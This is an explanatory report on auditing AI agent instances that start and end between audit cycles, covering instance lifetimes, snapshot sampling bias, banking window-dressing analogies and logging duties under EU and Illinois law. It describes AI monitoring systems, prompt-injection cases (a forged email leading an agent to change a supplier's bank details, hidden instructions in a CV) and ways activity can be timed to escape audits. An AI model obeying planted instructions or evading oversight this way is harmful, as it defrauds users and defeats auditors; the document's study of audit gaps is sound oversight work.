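# Auditing AI agent instances created and retired between audit cycles

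## Agent instances, how long they live, and how audits are timed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, edit a file or send a message, and chooses each next step based on the result. A company may start thousands of agent instances a day, many of which finish within minutes. Independent auditors review how the company uses them every quarter or every year. Most of the instances relevant to an audit have therefore ended before it begins, so the auditor has to rely on records made while they ran.

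In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk at a wholesaler asks an agent at 14:02 on Tuesday 18 August to find out why a supplier's invoice does not match the order. The agent queries the ledger and, four minutes in, starts a second agent to search the mail archive for a price change. The second agent finds a message, reports back and ends within ninety seconds. The first agent corrects the order. The message also gives new bank details for the supplier, so the first agent enters them in the payment system. It then writes the clerk a short summary and ends at 14:12. The wholesaler's next audit begins on 30 September, six weeks later.

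The ten-minute run is an *agent instance*, which is one running copy of an AI agent, from start to end, with its own task, context and permissions. The search of the mail archive is also an instance, and it is called a *sub-agent* because another instance started it. Both came from a *deployment*, which is a configuration of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The wholesaler can start one or many instances from it. On 30 September, the deployment still exists, but the two instances no longer do.

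An *audit* is a review, by someone independent of those who run the system, that checks stated claims or rules against evidence. Suppose the wholesaler has a rule that no software changes bank details without a person's approval. The auditor checks whether the staff and the software followed it. *Monitoring* is the operator's own checking of its systems, and an audit may use its output as evidence. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, every action by agents on its most-used internal platform passes through an automated monitor before execution. A second system reviews agent activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of a single instance's inputs, tool calls and results) for more automated review and passes about 50 to humans. However thorough these checks are, they are monitoring because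 Anthropic runs them on its own systems.

In a *snapshot review*, the wholesaler's auditor looks only at what exists or is running on a single date, such as 30 September. This can show that the deployment has write access to the payment system, but not that an instance used that access on 18 August. A *period review* uses records to cover everything that happened between two dates, such as 1 July and 30 September. It can cover the ten-minute run if the wholesaler recorded the run and still has the record.

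### Why the instance is the unit

Two copies of the same model can be doing quite different things at the same time. One may be reading the ledger for a clerk, with no power to change anything, while another works for the finance director, can move money and starts with notes saved from earlier runs. An auditor who tests the model learns only what the two have in common. Auditing only deployments would be much easier, since there are fewer of them and they change less, but it could miss these differences.

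Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, give three reasons why instances of one system diverge: users instruct them differently, attackers hijack some of them, and some malfunction. A review of configurations can miss a hijacking. If the message in the wholesaler's mail archive was a forgery, planted so that an agent would read it and act on it, the deployment's instructions, tools and permissions may all be correct and the money would still go to a thief. The usual identifiers don't single out one run either. Chan and colleagues point out that system documentation describes every copy at once, user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's, and the access tokens that software presents to online services usually identify a user or a device.

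Their definition ties an instance to a context window (the text the model has in front of it) and an initial user, which makes it roughly one chat session. They note that this omits memory. An auditor would want to add permissions and an end time, because the rules at issue mostly concern what a run may do and the auditor has to know which period a run falls into. It also matters which instance started which. In one of their scenarios, an agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different providers, and each makes scam phone calls. Investigators use the phone company's records to find the sub-agents, then follow links from child to parent to find the person behind the scheme. This is one of the arguments for giving instances identifiers and listing them in a registry.

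Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which documents a service for running agents on the company's infrastructure, defines an "agent" as the model, system prompt and tools, and a "session" as a running instance performing a specific task. An auditor who asks a customer of that service for a list of its agents may well receive a short list of configurations, without the sessions, and assume it is complete.

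### Runs that pause, split or repeat

The wholesaler's agent ran straight through and stopped, but many agents do not. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes coding sessions that keep running with no terminal attached, which the user can open, reply to and leave again. In the 24-hour production traces used in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), sessions spent far more time idle, with their state retained, than executing, and users could resume them after long pauses.

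Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded run keep its original identifier, because its earlier context and any earlier incidents help to explain what it does next. A provider that does issue a new identifier should link it to the old one. It also seems right for audits to treat a paused and resumed run as one instance with gaps. But a snapshot review that lists active processes will miss a session that is paused on the audit date, even though it could resume the next day with its old permissions. And if nobody ever closes the session, it has no end date, which makes a rule such as "keep the record for a year after the instance ends" hard to apply.

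Copying is a clearer case. If someone duplicates a run at its fourth minute and lets both versions continue, Chan and colleagues treat the two as separate instances, each with a link to the ancestor. The link matters because anything that went wrong before the split, such as a forged message, is part of both histories. Chan and colleagues also treat a merged run as a new instance with links to the runs it combines, since those runs may continue alongside it. They concede that users can get around this tracking by pasting the text of an old session into a new one, which leaves no link to follow.

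If an agent starts every morning at six, does the same job and stops, and each run begins with a fresh context, it is better to count each run as a new instance. One deployment then produces 92 instances between the start of July and the end of September, though people tend to talk about it as one agent that has been running since spring. The auditor also needs to check whether the agent changed between runs. Anthropic's *Start a session* explains that a customer who starts a session by giving only the agent's ID gets the latest version of that agent, so Tuesday's run may follow different instructions from Monday's even if nobody changed the schedule. If the runs also read and write a shared memory file, Tuesday's run can rely on a mistake that Monday's run saved there, so the auditor needs that file's history along with the transcripts.

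### How long agents run

The best-known measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and of traffic on its public API. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat.

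An instance usually lasts more than one turn, though. Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude begins to work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traces, reports an average of more than nine user requests per session and a 99th percentile of 137. Nine turns of median length make about seven minutes of work, which might be spread over a quarter of an hour or a week, depending on when the user comes back. By contrast, several sub-agents can start and end within a single turn of their parent, and Anthropic notes that their parallel work tends to make turns shorter. The turn figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude an agent that starts on its own at six in the morning.

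Outside coding, agent instances can be even shorter-lived. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) ran a customer-service benchmark on AgentCore, Amazon's agent-hosting service, and found that conversations lasted 33 seconds on average. Each conversation's virtual machine stayed reserved for another 15 minutes unless the client closed it. If clients never closed them, there would be about 28 reserved machines for every conversation in progress. A snapshot review that counted machines would greatly overstate the number of live agents and would miss the thousands of conversations from earlier in the day.

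METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out in its own study, this estimate measures how hard a task is, in human working time. The model may finish far faster, so the estimate doesn't show how long an agent instance lives, though it is often cited in this context.

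An auditor would want the distribution of whole lifetimes, from first input to final end, with sub-agents counted separately. None of these studies supplies it, partly because providers often cannot tell which requests belong together. Anthropic writes that it has no reliable way to group independent API requests into sessions. *SMetric* (2026) describes the same problem in traces from a commercial coding-agent product, where the requests carried no session identifier and the team had to reconstruct sessions and parent requests afterwards.

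### How many run at once

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its main internal platform had typically been running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once during August, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". The count excludes customers' agents, and the press accounts do not make clear whether it includes sub-agents or idle sessions.

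The figure counts the instances present at one moment. The total over a period also depends on how long each one lasts. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the rate of new starts equals the number present divided by the average lifetime. Having 30,000 instances at once would mean about 930,000 over August if the average lifetime were a day, and about 22 million if it were an hour.

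A rough guess within that range is about ten million sessions in August, with an average life of a little over two hours. Soni reports more than a billion agent decisions that month, and *TraceLab* has about 11 tool calls per user request, or roughly a hundred per session. The guess assumes that Anthropic's internal sessions were similar and that a decision is about the same thing as a tool call. Both assumptions are shaky, and the result could easily be off by a factor of five.

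Direct counts of sessions exist for other services. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyses a large production platform that handled 948,400 sessions in two weeks, or about 68,000 a day. The traces in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* cover one day for each of three agents: 141,376 sessions for a search agent, 35,037 for a coding agent and 2,386 for a more general agent. On the two-week platform, the busiest 5% of sessions made 56.1% of all requests to the model. A count of instances therefore reveals little about where the activity was, and an auditor who picks sessions without regard to size will mostly pick small ones.

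### How often auditors come

The *audit interval* is the time from one scheduled audit to the next. An internal audit function reports to a company's board, independently of the teams it reviews, on whether the company's controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options for developers of the most advanced models, and separates how often auditors revise their plan from how often they examine a given area. Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, require a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends reviewing the plan every quarter, which is easy to mistake for a quarterly audit.

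The institute prescribes no fixed interval for the examinations themselves. Auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues regard the annual cycle as the professional baseline and think it suits things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to approve a release. They doubt that it keeps up with the models, and cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, which would mean three in each annual cycle.

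Semi-annual or quarterly audits of the same area are uncommon even in high-risk industries. Each audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting, and the people who answer the auditors' questions are often the ones who would otherwise be doing the safety work. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this frequency for the highest-risk areas and the aftermath of serious incidents. Ad hoc reviews happen outside the schedule in response to a *trigger*, meaning an event or a measured change, such as a safety incident. They provide narrower assurance within six to eight weeks. The last option is *continuous auditing*, in which independent checks run automatically on records as systems produce them. Gomez and colleagues see it as a complement to periodic audits that is expensive to set up.

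Apart from continuous auditing, everything on that list happens at intervals of weeks or longer, while the wholesaler's agent existed for only ten minutes. Going from annual to quarterly snapshots would give the auditor four looks a year, but the chance that any of them coincides with a given ten-minute run would still be tiny. In a period review, the interval matters because records have to be kept until the audit. An auditor who comes once a year can in principle examine every instance from that year, but only if the record of a run from the first week is still on file in the last. That depends on the operator's storage settings and on what the law requires the operator to keep.

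## How much a scheduled review misses

Suppose the wholesaler's auditor takes a snapshot of the running agent instances every 90 days. The clerk's agent ran for ten minutes, so the auditor catches it only if it started in the ten minutes before a snapshot. Nobody timed the run around the audits, so it was equally likely to start at any point between two snapshots. Ninety days contain 12,960 ten-minute periods, so the chance of catching it is about 1 in 13,000.

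The same reasoning works for any lifetime *L* and any interval *T* between snapshots. The wait from an instance's start to the next snapshot is equally likely to be any value from zero to *T*. The instance is still running at that snapshot if the wait is shorter than *L*, which has probability *L*/*T* when *L* is less than *T*. An instance that lives for *T* or longer can't fit between two snapshots, so the auditor is certain to see it. The probability that the auditor sees an instance is therefore min(1, *L*/*T*).

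The table applies the formula to the wholesaler's agent, to its sub-agent and to an agent that runs for a month.

| Time between snapshots | 90-second sub-agent | Ten-minute agent | Thirty-day agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 in 350,400 | 1 in 52,560 | 8% |
| 90 days | 1 in 86,400 | 1 in 12,960 | 33% |
| One day | 0.1% | 0.7% | 100% |
| One hour | 2.5% | 17% | 100% |
| Ten minutes | 15% | 100% | 100% |

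For even odds of catching the ten-minute agent, the auditor would need a snapshot every twenty minutes, day and night.

For sessions that pause, *L* depends on whether the auditor lists open sessions or running processes. A coding session that stays open for a week but works for only seven minutes of it has an 8% chance of appearing in a quarterly snapshot of open sessions, but only about a 1 in 18,500 chance of appearing in one of running processes.

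### A firm that starts 10,000 agents a day

A larger firm might start 9,990 ten-minute agents and 10 thirty-day agents every day, or 900,000 instances over 90 days. The auditor takes one snapshot at the end.

By Little's law, the number alive at that moment is the rate of starts times the mean lifetime. Ten minutes is 1/144 of a day, so with 9,990 starts a day, about 69 ten-minute agents are running at any time. With ten starts a day, 300 thirty-day agents are running. The auditor sees about 369 of the 900,000 instances, or 0.04%. As the formula predicts, the 369 include a third of the quarter's 900 thirty-day agents and about one in 13,000 of its 899,100 ten-minute agents.

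Little's law uses the mean lifetime, not the median. The median here is ten minutes, but a few month-long runs raise the mean to 53 minutes. Using the median would give an estimate of 69 instances in the snapshot instead of 369. Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds for a Claude Code turn is a median, so it would be a poor basis for this kind of estimate even if each turn were a whole instance.

Taking a snapshot every day instead of every 90 days would raise the chance of catching a given ten-minute agent only to 0.7%, and it would take ninety times the work. Most of that work would be relisting month-long agents, each of which would appear in thirty snapshots.

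### Why the snapshot looks nothing like the quarter

Ten-minute agents make up 99.9% of the firm's instances but only about 19% of the snapshot. Instances in the snapshot last 24 days on average, compared with 53 minutes for all of the firm's instances. An auditor who treated the snapshot as a representative sample would conclude that the firm mostly runs agents for weeks at a time.

A snapshot over-represents long-lived instances, an effect statisticians call *length bias*. Let *f*(*l*) be the probability density of lifetime *l* among all instances. An instance's chance of being alive at the snapshot is proportional to *l*, so the density within the snapshot is proportional to *l*·*f*(*l*). Dividing by the mean lifetime makes the total equal one, so the snapshot density is *l*·*f*(*l*)/mean.

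A larger snapshot doesn't remove this bias. Bonnéry, Breidt and Coquet (2012), in *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection*, study the general case, in which the chance of selecting an item depends on the quantity being measured. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the sample's distribution approaches the weighted distribution, not the original one, as the sample grows. An auditor at a firm with ten times as many agents would get a more precise estimate with the same bias.

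Epidemiologists have the same problem when they survey a population for a disease. Their version of Little's law is that prevalence (the share of people who are ill at one moment) equals incidence (the rate of new cases) times mean duration. A survey misses people who fell ill and died before it took place. In *On the Incidence-Prevalence Relation and Length-Biased Sampling* (2008), Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson write that researchers "can only speculate as to the existence of such subjects", but they still estimate how often dementia begins among elderly Canadians. A 1991 survey screened 10,263 people aged 65 or over and found 821 with dementia. Researchers established roughly when each case began, then recorded by 1996 who had died and when. Addona and colleagues use these durations, corrected for length bias, to calculate incidence from prevalence.

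An auditor could do something similar by following each of the 369 instances until it ends and weighting it by one divided by its lifetime. In the example, this recovers both the 99.9% share of ten-minute agents and the 10,000 starts a day. The method would be a useful check on an operator who claims to run only a few hundred agents, but it assumes a steady rate of starts. Addona and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for an infectious disease, and it won't hold for a firm whose use of agents is growing quickly.

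More importantly, the weighting recovers only how many instances there were and how long they ran, but an auditor also needs to know what they did. If one ten-minute agent in a thousand enters new bank details without a person's approval, there are about 900 breaches in the quarter. There is a 93% chance that none of those 900 agents is running at the time of the snapshot, and weighting can't recover a kind of conduct that the snapshot doesn't contain.

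### The same gap in older systems

System administrators have long dealt with this problem, because many programs on an ordinary computer also start and finish within a second. osquery is a tool that lets administrators query a computer as if it were a database. Its process table lists only the programs running at the time of the query. The documentation calls this kind of retrieval "lossy" and gives the example of `ps`, a command that finishes so quickly that a query of the table will never catch it.

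The developers addressed this with a separate table of process events. osquery records each process when it starts and stores the event for later queries, so a process that lasted a tenth of a second appears as reliably as one that has run for months. The administrator has to set this up beforehand, and according to osquery's guide to process auditing, it can slow the machine and greatly increase the number of log entries. Velociraptor (2022), another tool for inspecting computers, offers the same choice. Reading the process list at intervals uses very few resources but may miss short-lived processes, while a live feed of process starts is more accurate.

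Cloud services are a closer parallel to agents, since customers create and delete resources automatically and in large numbers. Amazon's AWS Config keeps a history of how each resource was set up. For years it recorded every change as it happened. In 2023 AWS added a cheaper option that records a resource's latest state once a day if it differs from the last recorded state. With this option, a resource created and deleted within the same 24 hours leaves no entry.

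AWS later compared the two settings in a simulated development environment, where teams run tasks of less than an hour and then shut everything down. In one day, continuous recording produced 505 entries for container services, which run customers' programs, while daily recording produced none. Entries for serverless functions fell from 10 to none, and those for network interfaces from 1,477 to 303. Each entry records a change, so the 505 entries do not represent 505 separate services. Ten of the fourteen resource types were missing from the daily record, which included only network interfaces, security groups, subnets and private networks. An auditor with only that record could tell that the network had changed but could not see the services that ran on it.

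Daily recording saves money through the same omission. AWS quotes $0.003 per entry for continuous recording and $0.012 for daily recording, so daily recording is cheaper only if it removes more than three quarters of the entries, which is easiest with short-lived resources. At those prices, the simulated day costs about $8.90 with continuous recording and $5.30 with daily recording. AWS's *Recording Frequency* documentation lists lower cost and less "alert fatigue" as benefits of the daily option. An engineer could reasonably want both, so an operator can lose the record of its shortest-lived instances without meaning to hide them.

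### When the operator knows the date

The formula *L*/*T* relies on snapshot times being unrelated to when instances start. This isn't true if instances start only during office hours. If the firm's 9,990 ten-minute agents all start within the same ten hours of the day, about 166 are running at noon and none at midnight. An auditor who takes every snapshot at midnight, perhaps because the systems are quiet then, will never see any of them.

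An operator who knows the review date can also prepare for it. The best evidence that organisations do this comes from banks. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, studied how much securities dealers borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a dealer sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back at a set price, often the next day. This is in effect a very short loan, so a dealer can shrink its borrowing for a day and rebuild it afterwards. Doing this around a reporting date to look safer is a form of *window dressing*.

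Earlier research mostly used quarterly accounts or studied American banks, and found at most a mild effect. Munyan had confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 for 63 dealers in the tri-party market, where two large custodian banks settle the trades and about $1.7 trillion was outstanding on a typical day. He compared borrowing on the five business days on each side of every quarter-end with the normal level for that quarter. On the last day, borrowing was $169.4 billion below normal, or about a tenth of the market. European banks' dealers accounted for $150.9 billion of the drop. They began cutting back at least five days earlier and reversed more than half of the drop on the first day of the new quarter. Their borrowing fell at all 24 quarter-ends in the sample.

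American banks' dealers borrowed similar amounts in normal times, but their borrowing fell by only about $11 billion at quarter-end, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. Munyan attributes the difference mainly to reporting rules. American banks had to report both their quarterly average and their last-day figure, while the others reported only the last day. A one-day dip hardly changes a quarterly average, so the American banks had little to gain from one.

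Munyan's tests suggest that the fall did not come mainly from lenders needing their cash at the end of the quarter. Investors did withdraw some cash from money market funds, which are among the main lenders, but the withdrawals equalled less than a tenth of the fall in repo. The funds also had nearly $20 billion left that they could not place. Non-American dealers did not face higher borrowing costs, as they would have if cash had been scarce. Even when the lender was the same, European dealers' borrowing fell by 13.6% while American dealers' borrowing barely changed. European banks with thinner capital cut back more, which fits a wish to report less debt.

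Reporting rules are probably not the full explanation. In *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025) find that foreign dealers still pull back at quarter-ends, by amounts that have stayed stable over three years. But they note that similar pullbacks occur at many month-ends and predate the leverage rule that people usually blame, so different dealers may be reacting to different rules. In Munyan's data, total European borrowing did not fall at month-ends that were not quarter-ends. *The Regulatory and Monetary Policy Nexus in the Repo Market* gives his explanation some support, finding that regional differences in how regulators applied a later set of capital rules increased European dealers' window dressing by 80%.

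The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, attributed about half of the year-end contractions it had observed at the largest banks to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that it wanted banks to average their figures over the year, preferably from daily data, instead of using a single year-end value.

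Agent operators could do the same more easily. A dealer has to sell securities and buy them back, which may explain why the cuts that Munyan found were mostly in government-backed securities that are easy to trade. An operator can end its instances the evening before the snapshot and start new ones from the same deployments the morning after. If the firm in the example did this with its thirty-day agents, the auditor would count 69 instances instead of 369. An operator that knows the snapshot dates can fit any instance that lives less than *T* between two snapshots, so that the instance has no chance of being counted. The evidence concerns banks, and an agent operator's incentive to do this would depend on the consequences of a bad audit. But the banks were large and closely supervised, and they still did it openly enough to show up in the daily data for six years.

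### What a surprise visit changes

An obvious response is to stop announcing the date. American law has required this for investment advisers with custody of their clients' money. Under the final rule from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an independent accountant verifies the clients' assets in a surprise examination once a year. The accompanying guidance in the Federal Register (2010) says that the accountant chooses the date, gives the adviser no notice, and must vary the timing from year to year. According to the Federal Register's *Custody of Funds or Securities of Clients by Investment Advisers* (2009), the accountant also generally confirms the holdings with the custodian, the institution that keeps them, rather than relying on the adviser's word.

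Surprise examinations can become predictable. According to Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules*, SEC staff found examinations that took place at the same time each year. An adviser who notices the pattern can prepare as well as if the accountant had given advance notice.

If the operator can't predict the audit date, it can no longer schedule instances around it, and the assumption behind the formula holds again. In the example, the 300 thirty-day agents reappear in the snapshot, because the firm would have to stop using them to be sure of hiding them. Surprise visits barely improve the odds of catching the ten-minute agents. One visit in every 90 days still has a chance of about 1 in 13,000 of coinciding with a given ten-minute run, and one a year has a chance of about 1 in 53,000. The auditor also has to get the list at once, because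 if the operator takes an hour to produce it, every ten-minute agent that was running when the auditor arrived will have ended.

Surprise visits suit client money because the money should be there every day, and if an adviser has stolen it, it is normally still missing when the accountant comes. Some agent actions also leave lasting evidence. The supplier's new bank details are still in the wholesaler's payment system on 30 September, and an auditor who checks them with the supplier could discover a fraud without seeing the agent. But the details alone don't show whether a clerk or an agent entered them, or whether anyone approved the change. An agent that copied a customer list to an outside address would leave the list unchanged, so an auditor would find no sign of the copying in the current state of the database.

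### Missing by design and missing by accident

A snapshot review excludes ended instances by design, so it will miss nearly all of the quarter's instances even if the auditor is thorough, the operator is honest and the list is accurate. In a period review, how long an instance ran doesn't affect whether the auditor finds it. The auditor misses a run only if nobody recorded it or if a person or an automatic setting has since deleted the record.

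These failures can be serious, but their scale is different from that of a snapshot's omissions. If the firm's records lacked 1% of its instances, the auditor would be missing 9,000 but could still examine 891,000, compared with the 369 in the snapshot. An operator can also make records more complete through better recording and prevent early deletion through longer retention, whereas no improvement to a snapshot will make it include a run that has ended.

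osquery collects events only while its own process is running, so its event table misses anything that starts while osquery is switched off. Stored events also expire, by default after one day, and osquery deletes the expired ones after returning the results of a query. Unless the operator has copied the events elsewhere, an auditor who arrives on 30 September can't use them to investigate what happened on 18 August.

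A review can also miss instances that run across the start or end of its period. Benamara and Magnien (2011), in *Removing bias due to finite measurement of dynamic systems*, measured how long users of a file-sharing network stayed connected, and found that even continuous observation gives distorted lifetimes if the window is short. Windows of a day or less made long sessions look shorter than they were. About a week was enough for a stable average, but even ten weeks was too short to capture the most extreme sessions. In the example, about 369 instances are running when the quarter begins and about as many when it ends, most of them thirty-day agents. An auditor who selects only instances that started and ended within the quarter would leave these out. It is safer to include every instance that ran at any point in the quarter, and to check the unfinished ones again in the next review.

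A period review can also miss short-lived agents, as a snapshot does, if the operator built the record by checking at intervals. AWS Config's daily setting produces a series of daily snapshots, which looks like a period record because it shows dated changes across the whole quarter. If the firm in the example listed its running agents once a day and kept every list, the auditor would receive 90 days of records with no missing dates. Those records would include all 900 thirty-day agents but only about 6,200 of the 899,100 ten-minute ones. Before relying on such a record, the auditor has to find out whether the operator's system wrote an entry each time an instance started or only checked periodically what was running.

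## What laws and standards require to be recorded between audits

If the wholesaler's auditor came on 18 December 2026 instead of 30 September, four months would have passed since the agent that entered the new bank details ran for ten minutes on 18 August. Bookkeeping rules probably require the wholesaler to keep the invoice, but neither the European Union's AI Act nor the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois would require it to have kept any record of the agent.

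The AI Act comes closest to requiring records between audits, because from December 2027 it will set a minimum storage time for the logs of some AI systems. The American laws apply to the companies that develop the largest models, and the certificates that companies show their customers mostly concern procedures. An auditor may be able to examine a ten-minute run under any of these regimes, but usually because the operator chose to keep the record.

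### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act's logging rules apply only to *high-risk* systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of these. The first is safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, the management of workers, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Most AI falls into the lowest tier, "minimal risk", which carries no logging duty.

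Checking a supplier's invoice is not a listed use, so the wholesaler's agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk, even though it can redirect a payment. An agent the wholesaler used for ten minutes to rank applicants for a warehouse job probably would count as high-risk. The categories depend on a system's purpose, but an auditor would often care more about what an agent has permission to do.

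In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Its recitals explain that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only assist users, automate work or improve efficiency do not have one, even if they are built into a regulated product. Under this test, an agent that books a lift company's maintenance visits to save money would probably fall outside the rules. An auditor therefore has to know the provider's stated purpose, which the record of a single run may not show.

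### What a high-risk system has to log

The logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as the wholesaler.

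In Article 12, "lifetime" means the lifetime of the system, not of an instance. The article requires logs of the start and end time of each use only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in camera footage against a database. Those systems must also log the database searched, the input that led to any match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a recruitment agent, so its provider has to decide which events are relevant.

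A provider might decide that logging only errors and warnings is enough. An agent that ran for ten minutes and wrongly rejected forty applicants without a technical error could then leave no log entry. A deployer would struggle to monitor a system's operation without knowing when it ran, so the better reading is probably that every run must leave some trace. But the text doesn't settle this, and an auditor can't assume that every provider will read it the same way.

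Technical standards could settle what must be recorded. Companies that follow a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written to match the Act's requirements, are presumed to comply with those requirements. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the delays in producing these standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one on quality management in October 2026, while the rest were still in development. The international bodies ISO and IEC have also been working on a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, but no harmonised European standard on logging existed that October.

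Even if read broadly, Article 12 does not require transcripts to be kept. A log could show that the recruitment agent opened and rejected an application but omit the text the agent read and any reasoning it produced. If an applicant had hidden instructions to the agent in a CV, the auditor would see the agent's decision but might not see that the instructions caused it.

### How long the logs have to last

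Providers and deployers must both keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The provider's duty is in Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployer's is in Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. If these rules already applied, the provider and deployer of a recruitment agent that ran on 18 August would have to keep its log until at least mid-February, so an auditor who came in December could still read it. An annual auditor could not count on finding logs from the first half of the year.

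Each company must keep only the logs under its control. If the provider hosts the agent, the wholesaler may have little more than a list of its requests, and the auditor would need the provider's cooperation to see the rest. The rule also covers only logs that the high-risk system generates. In the invoice case, the best evidence of the changed bank details might be the payment system's log, which Article 26 would not require the wholesaler to keep even if the agent were high-risk.

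Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and both articles mention data protection law in particular. A recruitment agent's log probably contains a lot of personal data about applicants, so the wholesaler might have to delete some of it sooner. Financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires, which may mean a different storage period.

Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The start date hardly matters for a ten-minute run, but it does for a session that a user pauses and resumes over eight months. If the period runs from the date of each entry, the operator could delete the earliest entries while the session is still open. Counting from the end of the instance would prevent this, but would not work for sessions that nobody closes.

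The logging articles do not set a schedule for independent audits either. Deployers must monitor their systems, report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities, so an official could ask for a log at any time. But these provisions do not ensure that an auditor reads the logs before they expire.

### When the logging duties begin

The recruitment agent that ran in August 2026 would not yet have been subject to these rules, because under the Omnibus they apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. The National Law Review describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

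The Act also exempts some older systems, which could matter a great deal for agents. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, the recitals apply this test to each type and model of system. A stricter rule applies to systems intended for public authorities.

Suppose a provider releases a recruitment agent in November 2027, and the wholesaler starts a new instance of it every morning in 2029. If the provider has not changed the design significantly, the exemption would seem to cover every instance, because the type of system predates the deadline. But providers often change agents by replacing the underlying model or adding tools, so the exemption will largely depend on which of these changes count as significant. An auditor would need the deployment's release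 date and version history before deciding whether a missing log was a breach.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that agents run on. The Commission presents a voluntary code of practice as a practical way to comply. The European Parliament notes that, unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

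Commitment 8 is the part of the code closest to auditing, and is the subject of the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A provider has to allocate responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible also need adequate resources, including access to information. Gomez and colleagues explain that the assurance role involves checking whether the provider's risk processes are adequate and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The provider can assign this work to employees or outsiders.

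This means that someone is responsible for checking and is entitled to the information they need, which could include the records of agents' runs. But Commitment 8 concerns the provider's organisation and does not specify how long those records must be kept. The code's documentation duties likewise focus on models, their evaluations and their safety measures.

The code does apply to internal use, since providers are expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. However, Gomez and colleagues found that the risks of using advanced models internally before release were largely beyond the reach of external assurance. Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents were doing internal research and engineering work, so this gap could include a very large number of instances.

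### What Illinois requires

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The wholesaler would not qualify, whichever company's model its agent used. The audit could cover a large developer's own research agents.

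The auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the law, which mainly requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The audit report must cover the company's internal controls, any material deviations from the requirements, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. These requirements all concern company practices, although some of the required documents describe particular models.

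The law does not require developers to keep logs of agents' runs. Its retention rules cover the full audit report, which the developer must keep for as long as it offers a frontier model plus five years, and any text it redacts from a published document, which it must keep for five years. In 2033, an investigator could still read the 2028 audit report but might find that the developer had deleted the records it was based on.

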